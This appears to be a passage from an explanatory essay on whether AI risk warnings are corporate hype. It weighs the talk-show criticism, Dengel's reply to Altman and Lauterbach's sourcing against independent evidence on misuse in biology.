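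Critics often object that AI warnings are a form of advertising, because saying a product might help build weapons or transform the economy implies that it is very powerful, which attracts customers and investors. Large companies may also welcome strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. A version of this suspicion aired on Markus Lanz's German television talk show in October 2026. Ewald (2026) reported in *Bei „Markus Lanz“ wird klar, warum die KI-Giganten gerade nach Vater Staat* that a digital expert on the show sharply criticized Bill Gates's warnings about AI and explained why the AI giants were calling for the state to step in.

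Andreas Dengel of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) makes a similar complaint about the "singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI progress outpaces human understanding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that we are now in it. In *The real challenge of artificial intelligence lies beyond the singularity*, Dengel answers that OpenAI is itself among the companies pushing AI forward most aggressively, and warns against the hype.

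The objection has some merit in Lauterbach's case, because he formed his view of Germany's lag partly on visits to AI companies, which had good reason to impress a committee chair. Neither the platform post nor the September headline gives a source, so readers can't tell whether he is passing on independent research or what a company told him.

But a claim can be true even if a company benefits from it. Drug makers profit when people worry about high blood pressure, which does cause strokes. It matters more whether people without a product to sell reach the same conclusion. Many have done so about misuse in biology, including the researchers who want layered safeguards and the governments behind the international report. There is less independent support for "very soon", because much of the evidence about what the newest models can do comes from the companies' own tests.

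His conclusions also don't suit the companies he is said to be advertising for, because he tells German industry to stop relying on the leading American providers and wants public money for their competitors. But European model developers and data-centre builders would gain from his plan, so a reader who distrusts interested parties should be as wary of their figures as of OpenAI's.
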